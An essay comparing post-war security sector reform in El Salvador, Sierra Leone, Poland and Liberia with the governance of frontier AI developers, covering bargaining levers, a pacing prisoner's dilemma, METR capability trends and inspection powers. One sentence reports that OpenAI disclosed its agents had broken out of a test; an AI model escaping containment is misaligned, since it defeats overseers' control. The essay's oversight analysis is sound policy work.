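|---|---|---|
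| Stalemate | El Salvador's army accepted a peace settlement in 1992 | An amnesty protected officers, and some of the old police got into the new force |
| Defeat | Argentina's junta collapsed after losing the Falklands war in 1982, and a court convicted five of its former leaders in 1985 | After barracks revolts in 1987, Congress shielded most officers below the rank of colonel from trial |
| Foreign troops | Sierra Leone's army and rebels, after 2000 | UN troops left in 2005, but British advisers stayed |
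| Pay and pensions | South Africa's settlement protected the jobs and pensions of people who had served the apartheid state | The force shrank gradually, partly because the government paid people to leave |
| An alliance | Poland put its generals under the defence minister before joining NATO in 1999 | NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member |

Poland's civilian president, Lech Wałęsa, encouraged the generals to defy the civilian defence minister. At a dinner on the Drawsko training ground in September 1994, he invited senior officers to criticise the minister, and nearly all of them did. The minister lost his job within weeks. Western governments took the affair as evidence that Poland did not properly control its army, and a law that took effect in 1996 put the chief of the general staff clearly under the minister. NATO's influence was greatest in those years because Poland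 wanted to join and had not yet been admitted.

A bargain that ends a war can also limit later reform. Manea and Kostiv (2026), in *Pathways of Post-War SSR, Part I*, point out that post-war settlements often rest on deals in which elites divide control of the armed forces. Colombia's 2016 agreement with the FARC guerrillas, for example, covered land and drugs in detail but left out reform of the army and police, neither of which the FARC had defeated.

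### El Salvador

El Salvador's government and the FMLN guerrillas had been at war since 1980, and about 75,000 people had died. In November 1989 the guerrillas fought their way into the capital but could not hold it. During the fighting, soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. The next year Congress voted to withhold half of US military aid to El Salvador. The army could not win the war, and the United States was losing patience with it.

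The UN-mediated accords of January 1992 cut El Salvador's army from about 63,000 to 31,000 and removed it from ordinary policing. The three old police forces, all under the defence ministry, were to close. A new National Civil Police would take 20 per cent of its recruits from the old National Police, 20 per cent from the guerrillas and the rest from civilians who had not fought.

Each side had a way to make the other keep its promises. The guerrillas demobilised in five groups, and they held some back when the government fell behind on its commitments. They finished in December 1992, six weeks late. They also cheated by hiding weapons. In May 1993 an explosion at a garage in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, exposed a secret FMLN store.

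Three Salvadoran civilians, known as the Ad Hoc Commission, reviewed the army's senior officers. They interviewed the officers and relied heavily on evidence from human rights groups and foreign governments, because the army's own files recorded little abuse. In about four months they recommended dismissing or transferring roughly 100 officers, including the defence minister, René Emilio Ponce. President Alfredo Cristiani delayed acting on the recommendations until the UN complained to the Security Council and Washington withheld aid. In March 1993 a UN truth commission reported that Ponce had ordered the murder of the Jesuits. Five days later El Salvador's legislature passed an amnesty. Ponce and the last of the other officers left by the middle of that year, with honours and pensions.

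The government weakened the police reform in several ways. It moved men from the other two forces into the National Police, which was allowed to supply recruits to the new civilian police. It also transferred two whole US-trained detective units into the civilian police, and it kept the National Police going long after it should have closed. After television cameras filmed some National Police officers taking part in an armed robbery in June 1994, a new president hurried to shut the force down.

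The settlement changed the courts much less, and the truth commission's call for the entire Supreme Court to resign went unheeded. Soldiers were soon patrolling with the police again. In 2020 President Nayib Bukele took armed soldiers into the legislature to press it for a loan, and since 2022 the government has arrested more than 80,000 people under emergency powers. The accords ended the war, and former enemies served in the same police force. But once the last guerrillas had demobilised, they could no longer withhold fighters from demobilisation as leverage, and foreign governments had less reason to keep watching.

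### Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's peace deals of 1996 and 1999 both promised to disarm the rebels, and both failed. In May 2000 the rebels took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. Britain sent some 800 paratroopers, first to evacuate foreigners and then to hold the capital. The UN expanded its force to about 17,500, and Guinea's army attacked the rebels from across the border. By January 2002 more than 70,000 fighters had given up their weapons.

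The written promises had changed much less than the forces behind them. Sierra Leone is therefore good evidence that the bargain matters more than the text, although the rebels were also weaker by then, and the two effects are hard to separate.

British advisers then stayed for years. A retired British policeman, Keith Biddle, ran the national police until 2003, and British officers held senior posts in the army and defence ministry. In 2002 Britain promised ten years of support, far longer than most donors commit to. The army took in some former rebels and then shrank over roughly a decade to about 8,500 troops. It stayed out of politics in 2007, when the ruling party lost an election and handed over power.

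The order of events helped reform in Sierra Leone. Soldiers stopped the fighting first, disarmament followed, and the government passed a law on the security and intelligence agencies in 2002. Parliament's oversight remained weak. Britain paid for much of the work. Few countries could expect a foreign power to do all this, and Sierra Leoneans had unusually good reasons to welcome it.

### What the statistics show

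Researchers compared 34 comprehensive peace agreements that ended civil wars in 31 countries between 1989 and 2012. They recorded whether each agreement provided for reform of the army, police or courts, the reintegration of fighters, the regulation of paramilitary groups, or a UN force. They then checked how far the parties carried out these promises over ten years, and whether war returned by June 2022, meaning fighting that killed at least 25 people in battle. They used survival analysis, which estimates how a factor changes the risk that a peace breaks down at a given moment, if it has lasted until then.

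Promises to regulate paramilitary groups were the only security sector promises associated with a significantly lower risk of renewed war. Police reform and paramilitary regulation both seemed to help when the parties carried them out, but the plotted uncertainty ranges for both effects included zero. In a separate set of 40 post-war periods, peace lasted longer where people knew how to complain about the justice system.

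The researchers conclude that committing to SSR is pivotal for peace, but their results don't support a claim that strong. With only 34 agreements, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from army reform. The paramilitary result could also have another cause, since parties that trust each other enough to disband their militias may be less likely to fight again anyway. And because the study measured whether war resumed, it would count a police force that tortured people in peacetime as a success.

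### The Liberian experiment

A field experiment can better separate cause from coincidence. *Establishing the Rule of Law in Weak and War-torn States* (Blair, Karim and Morse 2019) reports one conducted with the Liberian National Police on "confidence patrols", which were meant to build trust in the police, as an earlier policy brief explained (*Building trust in a reformed security sector*, Blair, Karim and Morse 2016). In a 2009 survey, only 2 per cent of Liberian crime victims had gone to the police, while 38 per cent had gone to chiefs, elders or secret societies and most of the rest had told nobody.

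The researchers chose 74 rural communities and picked 36 at random to receive patrols. Teams of 10 to 12 officers from a better-trained and better-equipped unit held town meetings, went door to door, put up posters and played football with young people (Kuipers, *Community Policing in Liberia Increased Reporting and Lowered Crime*). They visited most of these communities four or five times in 14 months. The researchers surveyed 18 adults (about 1,300 in all) and five local leaders in each of the 74 communities, and checked police records of reported crime.

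People in the patrolled communities knew more about the law and felt more secure in their property, which matters in a country where disputes over land often turn violent. They were 16 percentage points more likely to report a serious crime. The extra reports came almost entirely from people whom customary justice tended to treat badly. Residents also reported fewer simple assaults and less domestic violence, though not fewer armed robberies, burglaries or rapes. Trust in the police, the courts and the government did not improve.

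Because the patrols were assigned at random, it is fairly safe to say they caused these differences. The drop in domestic violence is less certain, because people who have just heard a policeman explain that it's a crime may be less willing to admit it to an interviewer. The experiment was also limited to three counties and used the country's best officers while UN peacekeepers were still there. It tested how a reformed police force should treat the public, not how to make an unwilling force reform.

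Wartime memories may explain some of the distrust. Blair and Morse (2021) found that Liberians who had been harmed by state forces were more likely than others to think better of the police after good contact with reformed officers. They also found that people thought worse of the police where officers had committed abuses since the war, and that this could cancel out the gains from good contact.

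### AI has no peace settlement

Frontier AI developers have not lost a war or reached a stalemate, and they expect to gain by continuing. They also have no common leadership that could sign for every company training advanced models, as the FMLN's commanders could for nearly all their fighters. Developers disagree even about what they should be free to publish. Anthropic did not sign a letter defending models with downloadable weights (Willison, 2026), but its chief executive signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on slowing AI development that came out shortly afterwards.

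Competition also crosses borders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Disarmament works on rifles because a soldier who hands one in no longer has it, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can collect the copies.

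Still, security competition doesn't rule out oversight. Manea and Kostiv are studying Finland, South Korea and Taiwan, which faced stronger, hostile neighbours for decades and became democracies with armies under civilian control. Because they chose only countries that succeeded, their comparison can't show how often others fail. Reform also took a long time. South Korea's war stopped in 1953, and Taiwan's government imposed martial law in 1949, but both were still under authoritarian rule in the mid-1980s.

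### What governments have to bargain with

Governments have several things that developers want:

- **Contracts.** The Pentagon used its contracts in 2026 to remove a company's limits rather than add any. Staff resisted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies not to give way to the military as well. A government could equally make inspection a condition of buying.
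- **Chips and export licences.** A few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a few governments could cut a developer off. The US government has already used export controls on the models themselves. In summer 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
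- **Electricity and building permits.** A data centre needs land and a grid connection. Like NATO with Poland, the authorities have most influence before they say yes, so they would do better to grant permits that expire.
- **Liability.** Companies might accept inspectors in return for a limit on what they could owe after an accident. The US Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, while requiring them to hold licences and insurance. A cap that is too low would also give developers less reason to be careful.
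- **One national law.** Developers would rather follow a single federal law than many state laws, so they want Congress to override the states.

Of these, overriding state law may be worth the most to the companies, which makes it dangerous to grant early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework spells out the overriding of state law much more fully than the ways of measuring risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Congress could easily override the state laws and then wait years for the rest.

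El Salvador's staged demobilisation suggests a better order. Congress could suspend each part of state law once the matching federal safeguard was working, and restore that part if the safeguard lapsed. For example, California's requirement that developers report on models in internal use would stay in force until federal inspectors had the staff and access to examine those models themselves.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

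Staff at some developers have asked for outside constraints. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories of the letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* thought that automated AI research might soon move faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They also disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei, for example, opposes a general pause.

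The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 6 points. If both race, accidents become more likely and each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 3 points instead of 6.

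Suppose that an outside body can detect racing and fine it 4. If one company slows down, the other now gets 4 for racing and 6 for slowing down too. If one races, the other gets −1 for racing and zero for slowing down. Both companies therefore slow down, and both are better off. UN observers did a similar job in El Salvador, where neither side would disarm while the other might be cheating. For AI, the detection has to work and the fine has to apply to every serious competitor, including those in China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei welcomed a modest beginning, White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

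Without such a body, a company that slows down bears the losses alone. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the companies to work together on pacing. Competition law may make that difficult, since a joint slowdown is an agreement between rivals to produce less.

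These calls are useful, but they are much weaker than a signature on a peace accord. A developer that asks for tools to slow down later has given up nothing yet, and it may change its mind when it's ahead.

### Two years is a long time

In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The tasks are mostly software work, and METR measures their length by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, the tasks AI can complete will become about a hundred times longer during a two-year inquiry, which spans nearly seven doublings.

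| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | 1.1 times |
| Anthropic's delay in training | 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| El Salvador's review of officers | About 4 months | About 2 times |
| California's SB 53, from bill to taking effect | About 12 months | About 10 times |
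| Liberia's confidence patrols | 14 months | About 15 times |
| A two-year inquiry, such as South Africa's Defence Review | 24 months | About 100 times |

The public models METR tested could already manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would make that 2,700 hours, or more than a year of one person's full-time work. If that increase happened during an inquiry into AI that can do a few days' work, AI would be able to do a year's work by the time the inquiry was published.

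The rate at which AI task lengths are growing seems more reliable than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a 10 per cent error in the doubling time, task lengths could still grow anywhere from about 67 to 170 times over two years. The trend may also slow, and a model that can do tasks a hundred times longer isn't a hundred times more dangerous or a hundred times harder to inspect.

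Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow-moving politicians to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But lawmakers can grant inspectors powers before they know the details of what to inspect. A law could let inspectors enter a developer's premises, see its records and test its models, and let them decide each year what to test. A list of tests or a fixed threshold for computing power would go out of date as models improve, but the right to enter a building would not. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its computing threshold without a new act.

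Inspection can also be quick once access is in place. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers got the conclusions without much of the supporting evidence. A law granting a right of access would have to specify who may see that evidence.

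Passing powers first risks leaving them unused or misused. The Institute for Security and Technology's criticism applies here too, because an inspector who cannot measure a risk has little to enforce. Officials with broad powers and no published criteria can act arbitrarily. Nolan reports that the US administration had few rules when it restricted models in summer 2026.

This objection is much stronger against a power to stop a model than against a power to inspect one. An unnecessary inspection wastes some staff time and risks a leak, but an unjustified ban could ruin a company or punish a critic. Lawmakers could therefore give inspectors access at once and allow only short emergency stops, with published reasons and a quick appeal to a court, until inspectors have worked out criteria for longer ones. At METR's rate, a 30-day stop would set a developer back by just over a quarter of a doubling,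 which a company could survive if the officials turned out to be wrong.
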